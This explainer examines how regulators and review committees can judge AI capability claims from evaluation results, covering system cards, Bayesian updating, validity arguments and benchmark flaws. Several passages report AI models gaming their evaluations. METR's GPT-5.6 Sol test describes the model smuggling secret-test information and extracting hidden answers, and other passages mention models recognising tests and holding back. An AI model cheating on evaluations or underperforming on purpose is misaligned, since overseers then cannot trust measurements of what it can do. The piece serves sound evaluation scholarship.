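# Can overseers judge AI capabilities from evaluation results?

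## What is an evaluation result, and who has to judge by it?

An AI evaluation tests an artificial intelligence system under stated conditions. Testers give the system questions or tasks, record what it does and score the record. The result is a score, success rate, transcript or verdict, together with the conditions under which the testers obtained it. Most evaluations measure capability, meaning what a system can and cannot do. Others examine what a system tends to do, such as whether it lies. These matter to a judgement of capability mainly because a model might hold back during a test.

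The people who must judge AI test results are often not the people who ran the tests. A regulator, a board member or a company's release committee typically receives a long document about the tests, written by other people. A reviewer is anyone who must judge from such a document. An overseer is a person or body with the authority to act on the judgement, and is often also the reviewer. The reviewer judges a capability claim, a statement that a system can or cannot do some kind of task, and the claim always covers more tasks than anyone tested. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University think tank, is partly for policymakers in this position, many of whom remain unclear about how evaluations work.

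### The kinds of test

The main kinds of capability test leave a reviewer with quite different things to look at.

- A question-and-answer benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. It produces a percentage of correct answers.
- In an agent task the model gets tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and works through many steps towards a goal. This produces a success rate over repeated runs and a transcript of each run.
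- In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as virology or hacking probe the model by trial and error. They produce a written judgement, with examples of what they got out of it.
- A trial of human uplift compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who attempt it without. It produces a difference between the two groups.
- In a staff survey, a developer asks employees who have used the model whether it could, say, do a junior researcher's job. That produces a tally of opinions.

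Uplift trials measure how an AI system's help affects people, not the system alone. For that reason, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) leaves studies with human subjects out of its definition of evaluation. Developers still report uplift trials alongside other evaluations. For example, the *System card* (2025) for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 includes trials of uplift in acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming and knowledge questions. On that evidence, Anthropic could not rule out dangerous uplift, and it released the model under stronger safeguards.

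A score also depends on the set-up used for the test, so two honest teams can report different scores for what looks like the same model. Carro and colleagues list what a reader needs to know besides the model's name: the version, how the testers accessed it, its settings, its tools and how much computation it could use. Much of this comes under elicitation, the work testers do to get the best performance from a system through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. Some developers also test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which can do things that the public version refuses to do.

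### From task to decision

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks. Its engineers build twenty simulated office networks, each with ordinary defences and a target file on an inner machine. The model gets a command line, eight hours and no human help, and it reaches the file on 12 of the 20. The company concludes that the model can break into a typical small firm's network on its own. The developer's safety policy contains a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. A committee judges that the model has crossed this threshold. Executives then release the model with filters that block hacking requests, and reserve a less restricted version for vetted security firms.

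A reader outside the company learns about all this from the system card, the developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards. The right-hand column below shows roughly what a system card contains, though practice varies.

| Link | In the invented test | Who acts | What the card's reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach a file on a simulated network | Test designers, in-house or outside | A paragraph of description, perhaps a sample |
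| Score | 12 of 20 networks | The team that runs the model | A chart and some of the settings |
| Capability claim | The model can break into a typical small firm's network unaided | The developer's risk analysts | A few sentences of interpretation |
| Threshold judgement | The model has crossed the threshold | A safety committee | A verdict, with reasons of varying length |
| Decision | Release with filters, fuller access for vetted firms | Executives, sometimes a board | A description of the safeguards |

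Nobody need dispute that 12 of 20 is 60%. The argument is about the step from there to the claim, which concerns networks that no one tested and defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. Carro and colleagues warn against a confusion that hides this step. A criterion is the quality that the testers care about, here skill at breaking in, and a metric is the number that stands in for it, here the share of networks on which the model reached the file. A team that treats them as one thing can no longer ask whether the number was a good stand-in. (How far evidence and argument support the conclusion drawn from a score is the problem of validity, on which there is a body of theory.)

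Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives a real example of this chain. Published in September 2026, it reports biological and chemical tests relevant to two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, acknowledged some uncertainty, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. It ran most of the evaluations itself, though outside testers' findings also informed its risk judgements and its decision to launch.

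Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 based its CB-2 judgement partly on the observation that the new model differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Relying on the earlier assessment is a sensible way to save work, but a reviewer who doubted the September 1 judgement has to apply that doubt to this one too.

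The way a system card groups its tests can at least show readers which results the developer connects with which verdict. The contents list of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, separates the evaluations used to assess its "High" biological threshold from those for the "Critical" threshold above it, and puts "additional informational assessments" under a separate heading. The process doesn't always go straight from test to decision. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a release decision.

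### Having a reason

Philosophers distinguish between there being a reason and a person having it, and whether a result helps a reviewer depends on this distinction. Schroeder (2007), in *Having reasons*, gives the example of Ronnie and Freddie, who both like to dance. There will be dancing at a party tonight, which is a reason for both of them to go. Only Freddie knows about the dancing, so only he can go for that reason, and only he is open to criticism if he stays at home without some other excuse. Schroeder treats evidence the same way. If John told Mary that he can't stand you, there is evidence of his dislike, but you don't have it until you learn what he told her. Similarly, if a log on a developer's server showed that an engineer gave the model hints on nine of the twelve networks, there would be evidence of the hints, but a regulator who never saw the log would not have it.

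Knowing the fact may still not be enough. Lord (2013) imagines Lois, who learns that her fish contains salmonella but reasonably believes that salmonella is harmless. She knows a fact that is an excellent reason not to eat the fish, but knowing it doesn't help her decide whether to eat. Lord concludes that to possess a reason, a person must be in a position to know the fact and must be disposed to treat it as a reason for the act or belief in question. By "in a position to know" he means roughly that the person could learn the fact without a significant change in her situation as a knower. She is not in a position to know what is in a note hidden between the pages of a novel on her own bookshelf. Presumably the same is true of a transcript that a company would hand over only after months of negotiation.

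Lord later revised the idea, proposing that to possess a reason is to be in a position to show knowledge of how to use it. Way, in *How Important Are Possessed Reasons?*, finds this obscure. The fish is also tasty, which is a reason to eat it, but it is hard to say what the right way to use that reason would be when the salmonella outweighs it. Possession could instead be defined as a disposition to act when a reason is sufficient. But a reason is sufficient only relative to some set of reasons, and the natural set is the reasons the person possesses, so the definition is circular. The lesson of Lois's fish still holds, since Way too is moved by the case against treating possession as a matter of knowledge alone. A board member who reads "12 of 20" without knowing whether that is alarming is in much the same position as Lois.

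A person can also have a reason to do something when there is no reason to do it. Schroeder borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man has asked for a gin and tonic and holds a glass that, unknown to him, contains gasoline. It would be odd of him not to take a sip, and if he does he acts for a reason, yet nothing about the glass is a reason to drink from it. Schroeder infers that "there is a reason" and "she has a reason" describe two separate relations, and that having a reason is not simply a matter of there being a reason that one possesses. A release committee could be in the drinker's position if it relied in good faith on a benchmark whose answers had leaked into the model's training data.

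### A working definition

An overseer needs protection against both failures, the reason that stays out of reach and the apparent reason that is no reason at all. So a result is a usable reason for a reviewer when it meets three conditions:

1. it bears on the capability claim;
2. the reviewer can see and check that it does;
3. it could change the decision.

The definition is this reference's own synthesis, not one proposed by Schroeder or Lord. Schroeder denies that having a reason consists in there being a real reason and possessing it, but his argument is about the nature of that relation. We can still require the evidence behind a decision to be a real reason that the decision-maker possesses. The word "check" also makes the definition stricter than Lord's account, since a reviewer may learn a truth by trusting a developer but be unable to notice when the developer is wrong. The condition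 about decisions comes from the job of oversight, because a fact can be a good reason to believe something without making any available choice better or worse.

A score can look alarming and still not bear on the claim being judged. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell in the range associated with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top of the scale to distinguish between models, and because the campaign's targets were simulated rather than human. The result may bear on the claim a little, but it is not enough to judge by, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the reason.

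Failures of checking are harder to spot because the information that would reveal them is missing. If the card for the invented cyber test gives "12 of 20" but omits how many attempts the model had on each network, the reader cannot tell whether the result is strong or weak evidence. NPR found that system cards can give few details of how developers reached their results. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

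The result of a November 2026 biology exercise may have had no power to change the decision that followed. Teams of experts worked on research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model remained below CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Some number might well have changed Anthropic's decision, but readers who don't know which one can't tell whether 15 was close to it, or whether the exercise had any chance of changing the outcome.

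### How far a result should move a reviewer

The standard measure of how strongly a result bears on a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the result has no bearing on it.

Take the twenty simulated networks again. Before the test, a reviewer thinks it 20% likely that the model can break into a typical small firm's network unaided. She then learns that it reached the file on 12 of them. Suppose a model with that ability would score at least this well 60% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs such updates, tells her to multiply her earlier odds by that ratio:

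odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by six gives 6 to 4, which is a probability of 60%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 100 such models, 20 would have the ability and 12 of those would score this high, while 80 would lack it and 8 of those would score this high. So 12 of the 20 high scorers, or 60%, would have the ability.

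Now suppose that solutions to these networks had leaked into the training data, so that a model without the general ability would do this well 45% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.3, and the same score raises the reviewer's probability from 20% to only 25%. If her committee tightens safeguards whenever the probability passes 50%, a score of 12 out of 20 changes its decision only if the solutions haven't leaked. She has to estimate for herself, usually roughly, how often models with and without the ability would do this well, and she can do that only if she knows a good deal about how the test worked.

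### Why the question presses in late 2026

Large decisions now depend on results like these. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biology and AI self-improvement, and released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Legal duties are starting to depend on the same evidence. Anthropic tests and assesses its models under a single compliance framework for both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. NPR reports that executives of six companies have also signed a White House document pledging to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Yet much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As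 AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and the models' behavior is making results harder to interpret. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, which leaves evaluators to work out how a model would behave when it believes nobody is watching.

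## What does a high score show about a system's capabilities?

A high score shows that a system did well on particular tasks, in a particular set-up, on the occasions it was tested. Whether the score also supports a broader claim about what the system can do depends partly on how the evaluation was run and partly on what "can do" means.

### What it takes to have a capability

Philosophers have proposed accounts of what makes a person able to do something, and Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt one of them to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried".

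Their example is a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he gets one vase right, he may have been lucky, so we need to see him do it reliably. If he gets several wrong in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability, because bad light affects his performance and not his competence. He could also get every vase right without having the ability, if he had seen these vases before and memorised which are fake, or if he were sorting worn vases from well-kept ones and the worn ones in this batch happened to be the forgeries.

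Machine learning systems often succeed for the wrong reason. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote questions on which these shortcuts gave wrong answers, its performance dropped.

The word "tried" deals with cases like this and doesn't imply that a model has a will. A model tries to do X, in this sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. In Harding and Sharadin's two-part test, the output should change when we change something in the input that matters to X, and stay the same when we change something irrelevant. Suppose we ask a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, it will answer 58 when we replace 23 with 24, and still answer 57 when we ask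 for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model would also have given the right sum, but its answer would have stayed at 57 when we changed the numbers, which would show that it wasn't adding.

Their full definition says that a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries. Background conditions include the prompt, the settings and any software around the model. To apply the definition, evaluators would:

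1. decide what counts as success and write many test questions;
2. run the model on them under several sets of conditions;
3. discard the outputs that were not attempts at the task, using a test of "trying" that they chose beforehand;
4. check whether, under any one set of conditions, the model reliably succeeds on what remains.

The more outputs the evaluators discard in the third step, the less they can learn from the rest. The authors advise caution when a model tries only on a narrow range of questions.

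On this account, even an accurate, high score is incomplete evidence. A reviewer also needs grounds for thinking that the model got its answers by doing the task, such as equally good results on fresh variants of the questions. Such grounds can be hard to get. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves almost no irrelevant changes to use in the second half of the test. Nobody knows exactly how much a question must be reworded before a model can no longer answer it from memory. Harding and Sharadin also accept that behaviour alone can't always settle which explanation is best, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

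One objection to the definition involves safety training so effective that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest adding a condition from the literature on human abilities, that the action must be practically available to the model. Such training is hypothetical for now, since clever prompts still get models to do what their training discourages. By contrast, a perfect filter on harmful outputs would leave the model's ability intact, although the product as a whole would lack it. This is one reason to test a version without safeguards.

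### Doing it once and doing it reliably

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated attack on a computer network. The model completed the attack in three runs. If those runs were genuine, they prove that the model can carry out that attack with the setup it was given. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random, which could in principle produce any correct answer, but a network attack takes so many correct choices in a row that luck is a poor explanation for the model's successes.

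How often the model would succeed is much less clear. With so few runs, a standard tool is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For an observed rate p in n runs, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. So the same ten runs fit a model that succeeds one time in nine and a model that succeeds more often than not. Thirty successes in a hundred runs would have narrowed the range to between 22% and 40%. In either case the interval is about repeats of this one simulation, and other networks could be easier or harder.

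Which of the two claims a reviewer needs depends on what she fears or hopes for. Harding and Sharadin note that the bar for reliability varies with the capability, and that for some harmful ones a single success in any situation may be worrying. An attacker who can retry freely doesn't need a reliable tool. Even at an 11% success rate, twenty independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. If the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, the attacker loses the other nineteen and the rate matters a great deal. It also matters to a firm that wants to hire the model out as a security tester. (The seven failures, for their part, don't show that the model lacks anything.)

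### The steps from a score to a claim

People who design educational and psychological tests have worked on this problem for decades under the name of validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, bring their methods to machine learning. They follow the argument-based account of the measurement theorist Michael Kane, in which validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test. One test can be good grounds for a modest claim and poor grounds for an ambitious one. They put the idea in a formula:

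M ∧ A → I

A measurement supports an inference only when combined with a set of assumptions. An evaluator should state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. In practice this takes several rounds.

The inference usually has several steps. Freiesleben and Zezulka begin with generalisation, but an earlier step can also fail. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a rubric can mark the answers wrongly before anyone extends the result to new cases. The table applies the steps to the invented test from the previous section, in which a model reached a target file on 12 of 20 simulated office networks.

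| Step | What it concludes | What has to be true | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model broke into 12 of the 20 networks | The scorer counts every genuine break-in and nothing else | The engineers left a copy of the file on an outer machine |
| Generalisation | It would break into about 60% of further networks of the same kind | The 20 are a random sample, large enough, and the model has not seen them | Solutions leaked into the training data |
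| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other kinds of network, including real ones | Performance holds up when the networks and the measure of success change | Real defenders notice the intruder and respond |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at breaking into small firms' networks | The test captures what that skill consists in | The skill includes staying hidden, which the test ignores |

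Freiesleben and Zezulka separate the last two steps because extrapolation concerns performance on other tests, while conceptualisation concerns the underlying task. An evaluator can support extrapolation by trying the model on other tests, but conceptualisation rests mostly on argument about what the skill is. Freiesleben and Zezulka also add a step from claim to decision, which has its own conditions.

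Generalisation is the best understood step because statistics supplies the theory. If the conditions in the table hold, the average on the sample estimates the average on an endless supply of similar tasks, and we can calculate how precise the estimate is. For 12 successes in 20, the Wilson interval is about 39% to 78%. But the engineers in the example built their networks by hand instead of drawing them at random from a larger group, so even this interval depends on the assumption that the networks are typical of such a group.

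A score can be good evidence for one claim about a system and weak evidence for another. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is an example. Researchers used it to measure progress in image recognition, and the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When another team later built a new test set using the original method, the models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their order stayed the same. Other studies have also found big drops in scores but stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but only weakly supports claims about how often they will be right.

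A ranking of models is of limited use to overseers, because capability thresholds concern levels of ability. A committee that learns only that model B beats model A doesn't know whether either can break into a firm's network. The ranking helps only if someone has already determined whether one of the two models meets the threshold.

Claims about broad abilities such as legal reasoning need even more support. Nobody can observe legal reasoning directly, so a test of it depends on a theory of what it is and how it shows in behavior. The test can go wrong by leaving out part of the ability or by also measuring something else. The second error is hard to spot because it can raise or lower scores. For example, long, tangled questions on a legal exam will lower the score of a model that reasons well but loses track of the text. A model that has learned to pick the longest option will score too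 high if the correct options tend to be the longest.

### Leaked problems and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, had faults at two of these steps. Models must fix problems in real software, and automatic tests check each fix. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026 and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder reported this in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

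The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which tends to raise their scores and makes those scores less likely to generalise to new problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, a scoring failure that lowers scores. The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the total, had faulty tests. We can't apply the 59.4% rate to the remaining problems, because the auditors chose ones that models found hard, and a faulty test can make a problem look hard.

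Overseers can't assume that the two errors cancel, because the effect of a leak depends on what a model saw in training, while the effect of faulty tests depends on how it tends to write solutions. The errors may even combine to favor a model that remembers the original fix. It could pass a test that requires some arbitrary detail of that fix, while a model that worked out an equally good solution would fail. Some of the difference between two high scores would then reflect memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

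### What the number is supposed to measure

Even with perfect questions and marking, someone has to decide what the score is an estimate of. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the need for explicit theories of capability, argue that evaluators usually make this decision without noticing. Most benchmark reports give the average share of correct answers. That amounts to adopting classical test theory, a model from the early twentieth century that treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus random error ε:

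φ = θ + ε

Every question then counts equally. Item response theory, which many exam boards use, instead treats ability as something hidden that makes correct answers more likely. The chance of a correct answer to question i is

σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

where θ is the ability, bᵢ is the difficulty of the question, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Two models with equal percentages can get different ability estimates if one of them made more of its mistakes on the questions that separate candidates most sharply. Other theories describe a candidate by a list of separate skills and specify which skills each question needs.

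Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme, spotting sarcasm and recommending a film, and analysed the answers under four theories. One model was equally accurate on the sarcasm task and on a task about word categories, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower for sarcasm, because the sarcasm questions were easier. The two theories that model separate skills also gave different results. Under one, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. Under the other, weak knowledge of the world could explain them too, and the estimate of social reasoning from the same data was markedly higher. So a finding like "weak at social reasoning" can depend on which skills the analyst included.

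They also changed the wording of the questions. Theories built for human test-takers assume that mistakes are random, but a language model may do systematically better or worse with a particular phrasing. Jo and Wilson represent this by adding a term for the wording, s:

φ = θ + s + ε

Nobody can tell θ and s apart if each question appears in only one wording, so the study presented each question in 20 versions, with different instructions and, where relevant, a different order of options. Average accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the original wording and the new versions. Whether it rose or fell depended on the model and the task. Some rankings also changed. On questions about causation, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than the larger on the original wording but lower over the 20 versions.

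These were weak models, and stronger ones may be steadier. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and its mini version, both from 2025, the differences ranged from zero to about 8 points on film recommendation and were somewhat larger on a set of graduate-level science questions. Still, the reversals are a reason to be cautious about using rankings instead of scores, as worked for ImageNet, because the order of two models a few points apart may depend on how the questions are phrased.

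One reply is that a developer who wants quick feedback can use benchmarks as rough engineering tools without a theory of capability. Jo and Wilson don't object to that use, but they are concerned about other people reusing the scores to support claims about progress or safety. A reviewer reading a system card usually sees scores used this way.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one of its reasoning benchmarks. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A harness is the software that passes information to a model, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's actions. The foundation's Standard harness is neutral between developers, while its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context,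 the information the model has in view as it works.

OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores. Both positions are defensible because OpenAI and the foundation are answering different questions.

Harding and Sharadin would partly agree with OpenAI. They argue that testing every model under the same conditions isn't necessarily fair, since those conditions can hold one model back more than another. Kevin might need good light to judge a vase, for example, while a colleague needs to pick it up. A fair comparison of abilities would test each model under the conditions that suit it best, as long as the model, rather than the prompt or software, is still doing the task. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the Standard harness would therefore be unfair, because only Astra had a harness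 to suit it.

They also say that surrounding software can be treated as part of the model if it stays fixed in every evaluation, and that once the software is complex enough, the combination is best seen as a new model. By this rule, 99.9% is a score for Astra combined with OpenAI's context management, and it supports a claim about that combination. A reviewer who wants to know what customers or attackers could achieve should ask which harness they will have, and whether they could build one like OpenAI's. If they could, the lower figure understates the danger.

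### Sound results that do not join up

Reviewers usually judge from several results together, often from different teams. Reynolds argues that this creates another problem, because even if the evidence supports each of two inferences separately, it may not support the inference that combines them.

His main example is legal research. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers who review drafts from a search-based product catch 99% of the invented citations. These findings don't show that the reviewed memos will be sound, because the first study never tested whether the system can find the right cases, and the second counted only invented citations. If the product misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, then one memo in five has a serious defect even though both findings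 are true.

To catch such gaps, Reynolds compares the end of one study with the beginning of the next in five respects: the thing tested, the range of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered. If any of these differ, anyone linking the studies needs evidence that the difference doesn't matter. Two studies can share a label such as "legal tasks" or "the model" and still differ in all five respects.

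Two studies can match in every respect and still mislead when combined. In a version of his second example, with invented figures, a high-scoring system leaves a defect in 10 of 100 drafts, always by omitting a case, and reviewers catch half of those defects. A low-scoring system leaves a defect in 40 of 100 drafts, always by inventing a citation, and reviewers catch them all. The reviewers therefore catch 45 of 50 defects, or 90%. Someone who applies that rate to the high-scoring system will expect one defective draft in 100 to pass review, but five will. The 90% rate would apply only if reviewers caught the same share of each system's defects.

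Readers of a system card can easily make the same mistake. One test might show that a model without safeguards completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and another that the product's filter blocks 99% of hacking requests. Multiplying 60% by the 1% that gets through gives an attacker's success rate, 0.6%, only if the filter works equally well on the hacking tasks. But the filter test may have used blunt, one-line requests, while the hacking tasks consist of hundreds of small steps that look innocent one by one. In that case, nobody has measured how well the filter blocks attacks made up of such steps.

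Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework already has room for his point, which may sound like the old advice that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. That advice assumes the links form a chain, but evidence about AI often comes from separate organisations that never checked whether their pieces connect. Sometimes it is better not to rely on a chain of inferences. A law firm can sample its own requests, count the defects in the final memos and base its policy on that, without settling whether the model has a general ability to reason about law.

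### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Several of these problems arose together in June 2026, when the evaluation nonprofit METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an unreleased OpenAI model. METR usually measures a model's time horizon. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. (This resembles item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty.) A twelve-hour horizon means the model has even odds of success on tasks that take an expert twelve hours, not that it can be relied on for them.

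METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

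METR had to decide what to do with these runs, and its estimate depended almost entirely on the choice.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each row depends on an assumption about what the cheating shows. Counting the runs as failures gives 11.3 hours, which may be too low because nobody knows whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for solving tasks when it only cheated on the tests. Discarding them is closest to Harding and Sharadin's method, since a cheating run is not an attempt at the task, but it also leads to the difficulty they foresaw. Without the cheating runs, METR had no data for several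 of the long tasks that mattered most, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Two of them are also above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR regarded measurements with that set of tasks as unreliable. The lowest came from the standard method, which uses a rule that METR had chosen in advance for occasional cheating and that becomes much less informative when cheating is frequent. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR adds that how often a model cheats can depend partly on the wording of prompts and task instructions.

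A model that cheats by finding hidden source code and smuggling out information about secret tests has shown that it can do those things, at least in that environment, even though the evaluation was meant to measure something else. Someone assessing the model's hacking skills would want to see the transcripts.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Its own time-horizon test contributed little, since the estimate could be 11 hours or more than 270 hours. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and readers of METR's post, which OpenAI had to approve, could not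 check them from what METR said about them. The trend in earlier models is also only indirect evidence about a new one.

### Changing estimates and new tasks

Estimates like these also change for more ordinary reasons than cheating. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and test software in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. When models solve nearly all the tasks, there are fewer failures to show where their limit lies, so the estimate depends more on the analyst's choices. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and gives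 the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimate of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Critics have mostly attacked a later step, the inference from METR's tasks to real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, and the model doesn't deal with other agents. Few tasks require it to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise it for a mistake. Witkin thinks that, because of these and other flaws, we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

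Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that newer data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show models completing much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, this is a serious problem for forecasts that extend METR's curve to real research. Both sets of numbers could still be accurate, because work inside a company differs from METR's tasks in the range of cases, the conditions and what counts as success.

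METR has since published new tasks and estimates in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

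Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes weaker results on two open-ended tasks. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Two tasks are a small sample, and both depend on human judges whose standards may vary. But they bear directly on whether AI could take over AI research, because researchers have to decide what is worth testing as well as write the code for it. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks is good evidence that a model can do the coding, but much weaker evidence that it can make those decisions.

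## What does a low score show?

Failing a test is usually weaker evidence about a model's capabilities than passing one. If Harding and Sharadin are right about what a capability is, a tester can prove that a model has one by finding a single set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. To prove that the model lacks it, she would have to rule out every set of conditions, and a failed test rules out only those she used.

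A low score is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would probably have scored higher. Suppose the model in the invented hacking test had reached the file on none of the 20 networks, and the developer concluded that it can't break into a small firm's network. That conclusion could be wrong, because the testers may have given the model too few chances, or prompts and tools that didn't bring out its skill, or the model may not have done its best.

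### Zero successes in n trials

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all of n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely such a record becomes. To find the highest success rate that the record leaves open at the usual 95% level, we set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

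p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The table's last column gives the chance that an attacker with twenty tries would succeed at least once if the true rate were at the limit.

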